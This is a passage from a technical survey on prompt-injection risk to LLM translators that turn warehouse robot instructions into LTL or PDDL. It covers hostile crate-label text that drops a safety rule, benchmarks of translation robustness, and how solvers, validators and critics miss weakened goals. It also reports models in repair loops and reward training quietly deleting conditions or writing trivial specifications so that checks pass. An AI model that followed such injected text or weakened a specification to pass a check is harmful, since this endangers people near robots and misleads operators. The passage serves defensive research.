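The last measure is the direction of each change, meaning whether the translation is weaker than the reference, stronger, or incomparable (neither implies the other). Comparing whole formulas can hide a loss. Suppose hostile text adds the errand with crate 2 and removes the bay rule, giving `F(d ∧ c) ∧ F e`. The result is incomparable with the correct formula, because it permits driving through an occupied bay but rules out leaving crate 2 where it is. Counting only weaker formulas would miss this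 attack. Scoring clause by clause would show that the translation kept the delivery, dropped the bay rule and added a new task.

### Rewordings that keep the meaning

*LTLGuard* tests two kinds of rewording with one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The first keeps the sentence structure and changes only the nouns and verbs, as in "every request is eventually granted" and "every order is eventually shipped". All six sentences should produce the pattern `G(p → F q)`. The model alone produced it for three. With retrieved examples, restricted output and parser error messages, the model produced it for all six, but adding the LTL grammar to the prompt as well reduced this to four.

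The second kind rephrased whole sentences, in two groups of three. The version that had handled all six nouns gave matching formulas for only two sentences in each group. The model alone gave matching formulas for all three sentences in the first group and two in the second, but all three of its formulas for the second group were wrong.

One of the rephrased sentences, "No message is left undelivered", led to opposite errors. The model alone wrote `G(X d → F d)`, where d means that a message is delivered. Every possible sequence satisfies this formula, because a message delivered at the next moment is delivered now or later. The version with retrieved examples wrote `G delivered`, which requires a delivery at every moment.

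A third test used deliberately conflicting requirements about requests and grants. The developers reworded one of them, "requests will not be granted", in five ways. In the version with retrieved examples, only one rewording led to the correct joint formula. Two led to a rule against making requests rather than against granting them. For the other two, "requests are never granted" and "requests will never be granted", the model translated each requirement correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". In the warehouse, the same mistake would let the robot choose between making the delivery and obeying the bay rule. These tests show that harmless rewording can change the output, but they are too small to give a reliable rate.

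*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. A program generated 897 different formulas at random and 578 equivalent rewrites. Fixed grammar rules turned each into a stilted English sentence, which three language models then each paraphrased, giving 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest equivalence accuracy of five models, at 67.7% without examples in the prompt and 69.0% with them. GPT-5.5 reached 62.8% and 66.8%. These figures average over the four wordings of each formula, so they do not show how often those wordings gave the same result.

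Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Bayat and colleagues measured complexity partly by the size of an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the sequences a formula permits. With the other measures held fixed, a one-standard-deviation increase in automaton size multiplied the odds of a correct translation by about 0.44, while the same increase in sentence length multiplied them by about 0.91. A long instruction may therefore be translated fairly reliably if its logic is simple, but each exception to the bay rule probably makes errors more likely.

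Much of the apparent fragility of translation in the experiment came from unfaithful or unclear paraphrases. Human reviewers checked the paraphrases that no model had translated as expected, and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases. This raised average accuracy by 9.3 percentage points without examples and 10.7 with them. The reviewers did not check paraphrases that at least one model had translated as expected, so some faulty ones may remain.

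All of those sentences used placeholders such as "prop_1". When Bayat and colleagues replaced these with the coloured regions of a robot's map, Claude Opus 4.7 got 48.4% right. Names caused even more trouble in VLTL-Bench, a benchmark built from 43 sentence patterns (English, Walker and colleagues, *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, 2025). Its three settings are a warehouse, a traffic system and a search-and-rescue mission. The instructions vary the names of things, so a bench may appear as a "long chair".

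Chen and colleagues' translator scored 100% in all three settings when the names in the sentences had already been replaced by placeholders. When English and colleagues built complete systems that also had to find the names and link them to objects, scores ranged from 26% to 60%, and the best score in the warehouse was 46%. The most successful model linked 34% of the warehouse propositions to the right objects and actions, and it got every name right in 13% of the instructions. These were older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini, so the gap may have narrowed.

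The complete systems may have done worse than those scores suggest. Eight of the nine end-to-end figures are identical to the results of a different check, in which a formula has to accept one example trace (a sequence of states) and reject another. That check is looser than equivalence, which would explain how 46% of the warehouse formulas passed when so few had all their names right. The paired traces still help show the direction of an error, because a formula that accepts the rule-breaking trace permits something the reference forbids. The best warehouse system gave the wrong verdict on about 25% of these forbidden traces. However, a single trace can't reveal every weakening. A trace of the robot entering an occupied bay at night won't expose a formula that permits the same thing only by day.

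### Rewording outside robot control

Two studies of other formal outputs suggest that sensitivity to wording is widespread. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2025) had GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet translate mathematical statements into the languages of two theorem provers, Isabelle and Lean 4. When paraphrases written by Claude replaced the original sentences, the share of first attempts in Lean 4 that compiled rose from 37.5% to 47.2% for Claude and fell from 9.7% to 7.0% for GPT-4o-mini.

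The models had written those paraphrases from the formal statements, not from the original sentences. That may have made the wording easier to formalise, so the gains don't necessarily mean that ordinary rewording helps. Moore and Shah also scored outputs by whether they compiled and how closely their text matched a reference, and neither measure shows that the translation kept the original meaning.

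*How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) tested whether a translator refuses requests it should not translate, which is closer to a safety check. The models turned network operators' requests into measurable requirements, such as a minimum of four processor cores. Of the 716 requests, 195 were ambiguous, contradictory, malformed or unsupported, and the correct output for these was an empty list.

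Each request had three rewordings. The first added chatty sentences about the job before and after the request, the second reordered its conditions and added a sentence of background, and the third turned it into a hurried list with typing errors. None of them removed the fault in an invalid request. A reviewer checked all three versions of 100 requests and found that the rewording preserved the meaning in 95% of cases.

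The team tested four models, each with four kinds of prompt. In 15 of the 16 combinations, rewording made the model reject fewer invalid requests. The largest drop was 18.8 percentage points, for Gemma-4-E4B without examples in the prompt, which had rejected 80% of the original invalid requests. With examples, rewording lowered the rejection rates of the two Qwen models and Gemma-4-E4B by 4.4–11.4 points but their accuracy on valid requests by at most 2.5 points, so a test that used only valid requests would have shown little effect on these models.

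Ahmed and colleagues found that reordered requests and lists hid contradictions, while chatty sentences made broken fragments read like normal requests. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. But Balyo and colleagues saw a similar pattern with PDDL goals, where the most common error was translating a request that should have been refused. When the models accepted an invalid request in its original wording, they most often kept one readable part and silently dropped the rest. A warehouse translator that did this with the crate instruction could keep the delivery and drop the bay rule, even if the surrounding text was not hostile.

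### Changes the user asks for

The best evidence for the second test comes from the CoPE benchmark in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*. Each problem requires a plan to rearrange blocks or to find a coin in a house, and CoPE adds a constraint such as "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after." The constraints average about 16 words. Some change the starting situation or the goal, and others restrict the actions or the states along the way. Each of the two domains has 100 hand-written constraints, matched with 100 problems.

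The models wrote PDDL, PDDL3, LTL or code for a constraint solver, and also tried to plan without a formal language. According to the paper's summary, one-sentence constraints consistently lowered the share of correct plans, often by half, across four models and four formal languages. Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model, still lost around 30%. The evidence for LTL is more limited than for the other languages because it covers only the coin-finding domain and excludes constraints on the starting situation.

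The bay rule restricts the states a plan passes through. PDDL3 has syntax made for such constraints, yet the models did worst in PDDL3 on these constraints. After the models had corrected their syntax, a missing or misused `:constraints` section was one of the most common remaining errors. A rule that an operator states plainly can therefore fail to reach the planner even without an attacker.

Constraints also made translators more sensitive to unfamiliar names. When the researchers replaced every name in the blocks domain with a nonsense word, models that wrote PDDL performed about as well as before. When they added constraints to the renamed problems, the share of correct plans fell by two thirds or more for all four models. A translator that handles strange names and simple instructions can therefore still fail when an unfamiliar warehouse has a safety rule.

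CoPE scores plans rather than formulas, so a translator could omit the bay rule and still pass if the planner happened to choose the corridor. The researchers checked 20 samples for such passes, found none and called the rate negligible. But with none in 20 samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

A translator that mishandles the operator's constraints may also mishandle an attacker's, so the same weakness might hinder an attacker who wants to add a complicated condition to the formula. It does not protect against an attacker who only wants a rule left out.

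### The missing test of hostile text

Nobody appears to have published the third test for a translator into PDDL or temporal logic, though a very recent study may exist. The attacks on other robots and the rewording studies do not show how often a crate label would remove `G(p → ¬b)`.

An experiment to measure that rate could use a few hundred instructions, each with a reference formula divided into clauses. The translator would receive every instruction in four versions:

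| Version | Text added to the instruction | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | The reference formula |
| Harmless | An irrelevant note on a crate label | The reference formula |
| Hostile | A note of similar length on the same label, meant to change the formula | The reference formula |
| Authorised | The same change, requested by the operator | A second reference formula that includes the change |

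The harmless version is needed because extra text can cause errors by itself, as the chatty sentences did in the study of network requests. Suppose the bay rule is missing from 4% of clean translations, 7% of those with a harmless label and 30% of those with a hostile one. The hostile content then accounts for 23 points of the 26-point increase over clean translations. The authorised version would show whether a translator resists hostile labels only because it ignores all changes.

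Each version needs several runs, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The experiment should include several models and place the hostile text in different sources, such as a message pasted by the operator, a camera transcript and a retrieved document. Half of the instructions should contain a safety clause of a kind that models already handle poorly, such as a permission with an exception. STL needs its own set of instructions. *ReasonSTL* points out that most research on translation into temporal logic has avoided physical units and numerical thresholds, so there is little basis for guessing how often hostile text would change 1.0 m to 0.1 m.

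Testing with a fixed list of hostile texts would underestimate the danger, because a real attacker can revise a text that fails. The test needs an adaptive attacker who knows the defence and sees the formulas that earlier attempts produced. The attacker should develop the texts on one set of instructions and use them on another, as Burbano and colleagues did with images, so that the texts are not tuned to the test instructions. Testers also need to report the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of removing the bay rule, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

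Scoring should cover both the formula and the plan, because the formula score would miss a false fact in the initial state and the plan score would miss a dropped bay rule in any run with an empty bay. The formula score would include equivalence accuracy, safety-clause retention, the direction of each change and any added tasks. Refusals need a separate count, because an attacker can stop the robot with text that makes the translator refuse every delivery. For the plan score, a planner or synthesiser would run each formula in a simulated warehouse, once with a person in the bay and once without.

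### How ordinary errors hide attacks

A translator's ordinary mistakes make attacks harder to measure. Suppose a translator omits the bay rule from 5% of translations when the labels are harmless and 8% when they are hostile. An experiment would need about 1,060 independent translations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. If the rates were 0.5% and 3.5%, the difference would still be three percentage points, but about 340 of each would be enough. Using the same instructions in both groups should reduce these numbers somewhat.

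The problem is worse in daily operation, where attacks are presumably rare. Schön and colleagues measured the equivalence accuracy of two current models on three sets of robot instructions. In single runs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 97.2%, 91.0% and 74.0%, slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra on each set. Imagine a perfect alarm that goes off whenever a formula differs in meaning from what the operator intended. Of 10,000 instructions, suppose ten contain hostile text that successfully changes the formula. With Claude's error rates, the alarms would look like this:

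| Instructions | Ordinary error rate | Alarms from ordinary errors | Share of alarms caused by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands for a mine rover with a fixed list of propositions | 2.8% | about 280 | 3.5% |
| Robot tasks with places and objects named in the text | 9.0% | about 900 | 1.1% |
| Deeply nested formulas from the benchmark by Bayat and colleagues | 26.0% | about 2,600 | 0.4% |

All of these alarms would be worth acting on, because the robot shouldn't execute a wrong formula, whatever caused it. But the staff would have little reason to suspect an attack. After months of accidentally dropped clauses, they might correct the formula by hand, leave the label on the crate and face the same attack the next day. An attacker could make this more likely by aiming for an error the translator often makes anyway.

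An alarm only for lost safety clauses would produce fewer false leads, since many ordinary errors affect other parts of the formula or make it stricter. The staff could also repeat the harmless-hostile comparison on a suspicious case, translating the instruction 20 times with the label in the prompt and 20 times with a harmless one in its place. If the bay rule is missing from 17 translations in the first group and one in the second, the label is almost certainly the cause. If it is missing from two in the first group and one in the second, the translator probably made an ordinary mistake, although an attack that works only occasionally would look the same.

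## Do syntax checks, solvers and plan validators catch the change?

Most planning systems run automatic checks between the translator and the robot. Usually a parser comes first, then a check of names and types, then the solver and, for PDDL, a program that validates the plan. These checks stop many broken files, but none of them compares the file with the instruction, so a valid file that is missing one condition can pass.

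### What each check proves

| Check | What a pass proves | An edit it notices | An edit it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text follows the grammar | A lost bracket that leaves the file unreadable | Deleting `(closed gate1)` |
| Name and type check | Every name exists and every argument has the right type | `(closed dockB)`, because a dock is not a gate | `(closed gate2)` in place of `(closed gate1)` |
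| Solver | At least one plan or behaviour satisfies the specification | Requiring crate 1 to be at both docks | Adding `(at crate2 exit)` |
| Plan validator | Every step is possible and the final state satisfies the goal | None, if the planner works correctly | Every edit that the solver misses |

VAL, the usual validator for PDDL, simulates the plan one action at a time, checks each action's preconditions, and compares the final state with the goal. This can expose a faulty planner or a language model that writes plans with impossible steps.

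VAL's result depends on which files it receives. In the experiments for *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, VAL checked plans against ground-truth files. With such a file, it would reject the five-step plan that leaves gate 1 open. But a working warehouse has no ground-truth file, so VAL has to use the translator's. It would then accept the five-step plan and, if the file contains a false link through a closed gate, a plan that drives the robot toward that gate.

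The repair pipeline in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* uses VAL in this second way. In every run, the share of problems with a valid plan equalled the share the planner solved, so VAL doesn't seem to have rejected any of the planner's plans.

### Why a deleted condition never causes a failure

A short proof shows that solvers cannot detect deletions. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines a goal as a set of facts g. A state s is a goal state if it contains all of them (g ⊆ s).

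1. Suppose a plan leads from the initial state to a final state sₙ that contains every fact in g.
2. Delete one or more facts from g and call the remaining set g′. Every fact in g′ is also in g, so sₙ contains every fact in g′.
3. The deletion changes neither the initial state nor the actions, so every step of the plan is still possible.
4. The same plan therefore solves the task with goal g′.

A solvable task stays solvable whichever condition the attacker deletes, because a plan that meets all the conditions also meets any subset of them. This also holds for negated facts and `always` rules. The shortest plan can't get longer, since the old plan is still available. In the warehouse example, the shortest plan shrinks from six steps to five, but only somebody who knew the right length would find that suspicious. A planner with a time limit might happen to fail on the shorter goal because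 of how it searches.

The proof for temporal logic is similar. If φ implies φ′, every sequence that satisfies φ also satisfies φ′, so weakening a satisfiable formula leaves it satisfiable. A controller that guarantees φ also guarantees φ′, so weakening a formula can't make synthesis impossible. All the weakened versions of the bay rule `G(p → ¬b)` would pass.

Running a validator after the planner doesn't catch the change, because both programs read the altered file. The planner computes a plan for g′, and the validator tests that plan against g′. A plan can therefore pass validation even if g′ doesn't match the operator's instruction.

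### When a solver rejects an added condition

Adding a condition to a goal can only reduce the number of acceptable plans, and the solver reports failure if none remain. It would reject a goal that puts crate 1 at both docks, but it would accept `(at crate2 exit)`, because a ten-step plan achieves both that and the delivery. So the solver catches an unwanted task only if the robot couldn't have done it anyway. Even then, an attacker who wanted to halt the robot would succeed.

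Whether a temporal-logic solver catches the change depends largely on whether it has a model of the warehouse. A satisfiability checker examines only the formula. It would reject `F d ∧ G ¬d`, which requires the crate to be at dock B at some moment and never to be there. It would accept `F(d ∧ c) ∧ G ¬m`, which requires a delivery by a robot that never moves, because in some sequences of states the crate is at dock B from the start. A controller synthesiser with an accurate model would find that the second formula can't be satisfied, since the crate starts at dock A and can't move by itself.

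The reversed bay rule, `G(p → b)`, is satisfiable, so whether any check catches it also depends on the model. If the model allows a person to be in the bay when the robot starts at dock A, the robot breaks the rule at the first moment, and the synthesiser finds no controller. If the model assumes that the bay stays empty, the rule passes.

A few wrong files are solvable but give a plan with no steps, which is a warning sign. *PDDL-ART* (2026), which builds planning models from demonstrations, counts these plans separately because they pass its feasibility test but suggest a wrong initial state or goal. In the warehouse example, this count would flag the false fact that crate 1 is already at dock B and the change from "and" to "or" that left the robot parked. It would not flag the missing gate condition, which still gives a normal-looking plan.

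### The gap between valid and correct output

The proof shows that a wrong file can pass, and Planetarium measured how often this happens without an attacker. The benchmark has 145,918 pairs of descriptions and PDDL problems in three domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. When Zuo and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024 without giving it examples, 96.1% of the PDDL problems it wrote were parseable and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct, so about three-quarters of the solvable problems were wrong. However, the models often declared object types in domains that don't use them, which is unlike dropping a condition, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

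The benchmark decides whether a problem is correct by comparing it with a reference file. Two equivalent files can list facts in different orders or use different object names, so a program converts each file into a graph instead of comparing the text directly. Each object and each fact is a node, and edges connect each fact to its objects. Labels on the edges record the predicate, the object's position in the fact, and whether the fact belongs to the initial state or the goal. For `(at crate1 dockB)`, one edge connects the fact to `crate1` as the first argument, and another connects it to `dockB` as the second.

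The program then completes each goal by adding every fact that holds in all reachable goal states. In the warehouse, no action can remove the link from the bay to dock B, so a goal that mentions this link is equivalent to the same goal without it. Finally, the program looks for a one-to-one matching between the two graphs that preserves all the labels.

This comparison would detect the deletion of `(closed gate1)`. The altered graph lacks a node, and the completion step would not restore it, because the robot can deliver the crate and leave the gate open. The comparison would also detect a swap to gate 2, since the two gates connect different places. However, it needs a reference file, and Zuo and colleagues implemented the completion step for only three domains.

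Results on the benchmark have improved since 2024. Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 13,203 of the benchmark's pairs in *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, produced an equivalent problem about 32% of the time. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of parseable problems but one of the lowest shares of equivalent ones, so a team that chose a translator by syntax alone could have picked one of the least accurate models.

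The newer models in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* did far better. On about 60 Planetarium problems, GPT-5.5 matched the reference 93% of the time without an example in the prompt and 98% with one, and Claude Opus 4.7 matched it every time after repair. These problems were probably easier than most in Planetarium. Together with a similar set from another benchmark, they averaged 13 initial facts and five goal facts, while about 80% of the problems in the full Planetarium dataset have more than 40 facts.

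GPT-5.5's output also passed all the pipeline's checks on at least 97% of problems with durations, numerical quantities and an objective to minimise, but it had the same structure as the reference on only 7–13%. A file can fail this strict comparison and still describe the right task, so the true error rate is unknown.

For NL-PDDL-Bench, Jiang and colleagues generated about 1.7 million pairs of descriptions and problems in 13 domains, then kept the roughly 460,000 that a planner could solve. On a test set of 1,000, Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning wrote parseable files 76.3% of the time, but a planner could solve only 9.7% of those, or about 7% of its output. Fine-tuning raised the parseable share to 85.7% and the solvable share of those files to 80.1%. The solver caught most of the errors, unlike in Planetarium, because many files lacked facts that the planner needed.

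NL-PDDL-Bench also measures how many facts a file shares with the reference and whether the two files lead to similar plans. Neither measure would reliably reveal the missing gate condition. If the warehouse problem has 20 distinct facts, losing one leaves an overlap of 95%. The overlap might not fall at all, because the published formula treats a specification as a single set of facts, and `(closed gate1)` is also in the initial state. The two files also lead to the same plan whenever the bay is empty.

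### Restricting the output to a grammar

Some translators enforce syntax while the model is writing. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes one called GraFT. A language model writes a formula one token (a short piece of text) at a time, scoring every possible token at each step. GraFT tracks the formula so far and sets the score of any token that would break the grammar to minus infinity. This leaves the model between one and 20 tokens to choose from each time, and the finished formula is always grammatical.

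The grammar guarantees only that the formula is well formed. At the start of the bay rule, it allows both `G` and `F`. After `G(p →`, the model can write either `¬` or `b`, so the grammar allows both the correct rule and its reverse. If hostile text made the wrong token more likely, the grammar would not block it.

GraFT's results show that a grammatical formula can still have the wrong meaning. After training on 2,000 examples, GraFT translated at least 99% of the test sentences correctly on each of three datasets. When the researchers trained it on two datasets and tested it on the third, accuracy fell to 63.2%, 41.1% or 21.2%, depending on the test dataset, although every formula was still grammatical. The translator by Chen and colleagues scored lower in the same tests, so a grammar seems to help a model learn.

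### Repair loops that stop when the planner succeeds

A repair loop returns error messages to the translator and accepts a correction once it meets the loop's stopping rule. If the loop stops as soon as the planner finds a plan, it will accept any edit that makes the task solvable, including one that removes a condition the operator wanted.

Suppose a fault leaves gate 1 able to open but not close, and the domain file reflects this. With a person in the bay, no plan can deliver the crate and end with gate 1 closed. The system should tell the operator this. A repair loop could instead delete `(closed gate1)`, delete the bay rule, or remove the person from the initial state. Each of these one-line changes makes the planner succeed. By the proof above, deleting a condition can make an unsolvable task solvable but never the reverse, so a loop with this stopping rule tends toward deletions.

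An attacker might get the bay rule removed without asking for its deletion. If hostile text adds a condition that conflicts with the rule, the planner fails, and the model may remove the rule to resolve the conflict.

Asking for small edits doesn't remove the risk, because deleting a condition is a small edit. Jiang and colleagues tell their model to make minimal changes and preserve the task's meaning. With a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, their loop raised the solvable share of parseable files from 77.2% to 78.9%, while the overlap with the reference facts fell from 81.2% to 80.8%. This pattern would be expected if the model sometimes dropped conditions, but the changes are too small to establish that it did.

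Other loops can change the actions. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025), a language model looks for flaws in the domain after a report that a task is unsolvable. In the paper's example, it adds a missing action for starting a microwave. In the warehouse, the same process could add an action that the robot cannot perform, or one that bypasses a gate. But after a successful plan, the system also asks a model whether the robot has violated an unstated expectation, for example by leaving a mess. That check might catch an open gate even if the gate is no longer in the goal.

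*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao et al., 2026) comes closest to measuring whether repair loops drop conditions. Models wrote complete PDDL specifications for four domains, and the loops allowed up to five repairs. A separate program then compared the goal, objects and actions in each solvable specification with those in a reference. The first row below gives the results for up to six independent attempts without repair.

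| Method | Solvable | Solvable and faithful | Unfaithful share of solvable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, independent attempts | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, repair loop | 49.8% | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o, repair loop | 54.3% | 43.0% | 20.8% |

For Qwen, repair raised the share of all tasks that ended with a solvable but wrong specification from 7.7% to 12.3%, because it made more specifications solvable. Among solvable specifications, 22.1% were wrong without repair and 24.7% with it, a difference within the reported margins of error. A robot that executed every solvable specification would therefore do the wrong thing more often with the repair loop.

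These results don't show whether the repairs removed any conditions. No published study appears to have compared each specification before and after repair, which is what finding out would require. The comparison would be easy to add to a working system, which could stop for the operator's confirmation whenever a condition disappeared between two attempts. It would not catch a condition that was already missing from the first draft.

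Zhang and colleagues found many weakened goals when they used solver success as the only training reward. Of the solvable specifications, 35.7% were unfaithful, and 38.4% of the unfaithful ones had weakened goals, which is about 14% of all solvable specifications. Their full method, which trains one model to write, score and repair specifications, reduced the unfaithful share to 6.4%. The paper's figures need some caution because two of its tables seem inconsistent. For the version without the scoring role, one table gives a success rate of 0% on a domain with disguised names, while the other gives 13% for faithful successes alone.

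Work on other formal languages has found the same incentive. In *FormaRL* (2025), which covers the formalisation of mathematics, a model trained without a check on meaning soon wrote the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem, because that statement always passed the syntax check. *SpecRL* (2026), on specifications for computer programs, gives no reward for trivial conditions such as "true", since an empty specification that passes verification could otherwise score higher than a nontrivial one that fails. Both papers study training, so they don't show how often a repair loop would produce similarly trivial output.

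### Adding a language-model critic

The September 2026 pipeline in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* has a stricter stopping rule. It accepts a file only if the file passes the parser, the name and type check, the planner and VAL, and a language-model critic labels it faithful to the description. The loop also ends if the model returns the same file twice, if no check produces usable feedback, or after three attempts.

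The critic's instructions directly cover deletions by telling it to reject a file that solves a "weaker" task. With GPT-4.1-mini as both translator and critic, and one example in the prompt, the planner solved 83.3% of the Planetarium problems, the pipeline accepted 58.3%, and only 41.7% matched the reference. The critic therefore rejected many files that the planner could solve, but still accepted some wrong ones.

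A manual audit of 24 of the critic's decisions gives a better idea of its reliability:

| Critic's decision | Faithful file | Unfaithful file |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 9 | 3 |
| Reject | 8 | 4 |

A third of the rejected files were unfaithful, compared with a quarter of the accepted ones, so a rejection was only weak evidence that a file was unfaithful. The sample is small, and the researchers chose it to cover different kinds of case. One missed error closely resembles a deleted condition: the description asked for a plan that minimised how often a rover recharged, but the file omitted this requirement and the critic accepted the file.

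False rejections are also harmful because they trigger repairs to files that were already correct. On 60 problems from three other domains, the share that matched the reference's structure fell during repair from 66.7% to 56.7% without an example in the prompt, and from 71.7% to 65.0% with one.

Newer models make fewer errors, but a critic may still miss those that remain. In the GPT-5.5 run without an example, the pipeline accepted all 59 completed Planetarium problems without flagging the four that did not match the reference.

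The critic's instructions are also more lenient about additions than omissions. They tell it to tolerate extra goal facts that are consistent with the requested outcome, and to lean towards accepting when the automatic checks pass. Moving crate 2 to the exit doesn't contradict delivering crate 1, so the critic might accept the extra goal.

These tests did not cover hostile text, which poses a further problem because the critic judges the file against the same description the translator read. If that description includes text from a crate label, and the label leads the translator to drop the gate condition, the critic may also read the label as part of the task and judge the shortened goal faithful. Giving the critic only the operator's own words would avoid this, provided the system can tell which words those are.

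## What can logical-equivalence checking catch?

Given the translator's formula and a trusted formula for the same instruction, a program can determine whether the two permit exactly the same behaviours. If they don't, it can produce a sequence that one permits and the other forbids. Unlike a language-model critic, the program never reads the crate label. For LTL, this comparison catches every change in a formula's meaning, including all the edits to the bay rule that a solver accepts, but the trusted formula is hard to obtain.

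### Turning a formula into a machine

To compare two LTL formulas, a program converts each into a Büchi automaton, because the formulas describe infinite sequences and it can't try those one by one. A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that reads a sequence one moment at a time and accepts exactly the sequences the formula permits. Each arrow between its states carries a condition on the propositions, and the machine can follow the arrow only when that condition is true. Some states are marked as accepting, and the machine accepts a sequence if it can visit accepting states infinitely often while reading it.

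The machine for the bay rule, `G(p → ¬b)`, has one accepting state with an arrow back to itself, labeled "not both p and b". If the robot and a person are ever in the bay together, no arrow applies and the machine rejects the sequence.

The machine for the delivery formula, `F(d ∧ c)`, has two states. It starts in "waiting", which is not accepting, and can stay there for any number of steps. When d and c are both true, it can move to "done", which is accepting, and stay there forever. If the delivery never happens, the machine never leaves "waiting", so it rejects the sequence.

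Every LTL formula has such a machine, a result that *Automated Channel Fault Analysis with Tofu* (2026) attributes to Vardi and Wolper. To check whether a new formula permits anything the old one forbids, the program builds one machine for the new formula and another for the negation of the old one. It then combines them into a product, which accepts a sequence only if both machines accept it. If the product accepts nothing, the new formula implies the old one. Otherwise, the program can read off an accepted sequence, called a witness.

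### Finding the deleted clause

Suppose the translator has written `F(d ∧ c)` instead of `F(d ∧ c) ∧ G(p → ¬b)`. A sequence violates the original if the delivery never happens, or if the robot and a person are in the bay together at some moment. The negation of the original is therefore:

`G ¬(d ∧ c) ∨ F(p ∧ b)`

The program looks for a sequence that satisfies both this negation and the new formula:

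1. A sequence that satisfies `G ¬(d ∧ c)` never contains the delivery, which the new formula requires. This half of the negation gives no witness.
2. For `F(p ∧ b)`, the negation's machine waits until p and b are both true, then accepts whatever follows. The delivery machine can stay in "waiting" until then.
3. When d and c are both true at a later moment, the delivery machine moves to "done". Both machines are now in accepting states and can stay there for ever.

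The conditions along this path give the witness `{p, b}, {d, c}, {d, c}, …`. The robot and a person are in the bay at the first moment, and from the second moment on, the crate is at dock B with the gate closed.

Next, the program swaps the formulas and looks for a sequence that the original permits and the new formula forbids. None exists, because such a sequence would have to contain the delivery and also never contain it. The original implies the new formula but not vice versa, so the translator has weakened the specification.

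The two answers together classify any change. In the table, "old" is the full crate formula:

| New formula | Permitted by new, forbidden by old | Permitted by old, forbidden by new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `F(d ∧ c) ∧ G(b → ¬p)` | Nothing | Nothing | Equivalent |
| `F(d ∧ c)` | `{p, b}, {d, c}, …` | Nothing | Weaker |
| `F(d ∧ c) ∧ G ¬b` | Nothing | `{b}, {d, c}, …` | Stronger |
| `F(d ∧ c) ∧ F e` | `{p, b}, {d, c, e}, …` | `{d, c}, {d, c}, …` | Incomparable |

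In the first witness, the robot is in an occupied bay, which shows that the last formula lacks the bay rule. The result "incomparable" alone doesn't show this. Testing separately whether the new formula implies each clause of the old one would also identify the missing rule.

Spot, an open-source library for LTL and automata, can do all of this. *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (Duret-Lutz, 2026) gives the implication test as a short Python function. Its example compares `G(p → F q)` with `G p → F q`, the same bracket error that appears in the translation prompt by Cosler and colleagues. If p is a request and q a grant, Spot's witness is a sequence in which a request at the second moment is never granted, which the second formula permits but the first forbids. Spot's web version also lets a user enter two formulas and see sequences that distinguish them.

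*CoT-TL* (2024) describes a translator that uses Spot to check whether a generated formula has a workable automaton, and prompts the language model again if it doesn't. This tests only satisfiability, not equivalence, so it can't catch a weakening.

### How long the comparison takes

In the worst case, the size of the machine grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Suppose an instruction lists n errands that the robot may do in any order. The machine needs a separate state for each combination of finished errands, and there are 2ⁿ combinations. Ten errands need 1,024 states, and twenty need more than a million. Checking LTL equivalence is PSPACE-complete. It can be done with a polynomial amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time.

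Formulas for ordinary robot instructions are much easier to check. In *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) timed a system that checks navigation formulas against safety rules. In each round, the language model took 0.76 seconds to write the formula, Spot took about 0.01 seconds to build the automata, and another tool, RABIT, took about 0.02 seconds to compare them. The timed formulas may resemble those in the paper's first training set, which had a median of nine propositions and six temporal operators.

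Bayat and colleagues used Spot to score translations of formulas with up to ten propositions and nine levels of nested temporal operators. Scoring all five models would have taken about 59,000 comparisons. They give no running times, but the comparisons were evidently practical at that scale.

Spot can also abandon a construction that grows too large (Duret-Lutz, Renault and colleagues, 2022, *From Spot 2.0 to Spot 2.10*). A robot's software should treat an abandoned check as a failure. Otherwise, an attacker could get a formula through by adding errands until Spot abandoned the check.

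### Signal temporal logic

Comparing STL formulas works the same way. If a translator lowers the threshold in the distance rule from 1.0 m to 0.2 m, a constant distance of 0.5 m is a witness, because it satisfies the edited rule and violates the original. If the translator instead shortens the window from 300 to 30 seconds, a witness is a trajectory in which the robot stays 2 m away until it comes within 0.5 m at 120 seconds.

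Equivalence-checking tools for STL are less mature than those for LTL. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, call equivalence between arbitrary STL formulas challenging to determine because the formulas combine numerical conditions, time windows and nested operators. The translation method *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) has a language model compare the instruction with a plain-language version of the STL formula and score the match from 0 to 100 on four criteria, including time limits. Unlike an empty product, which proves equivalence, a high score reflects only the model's judgment.

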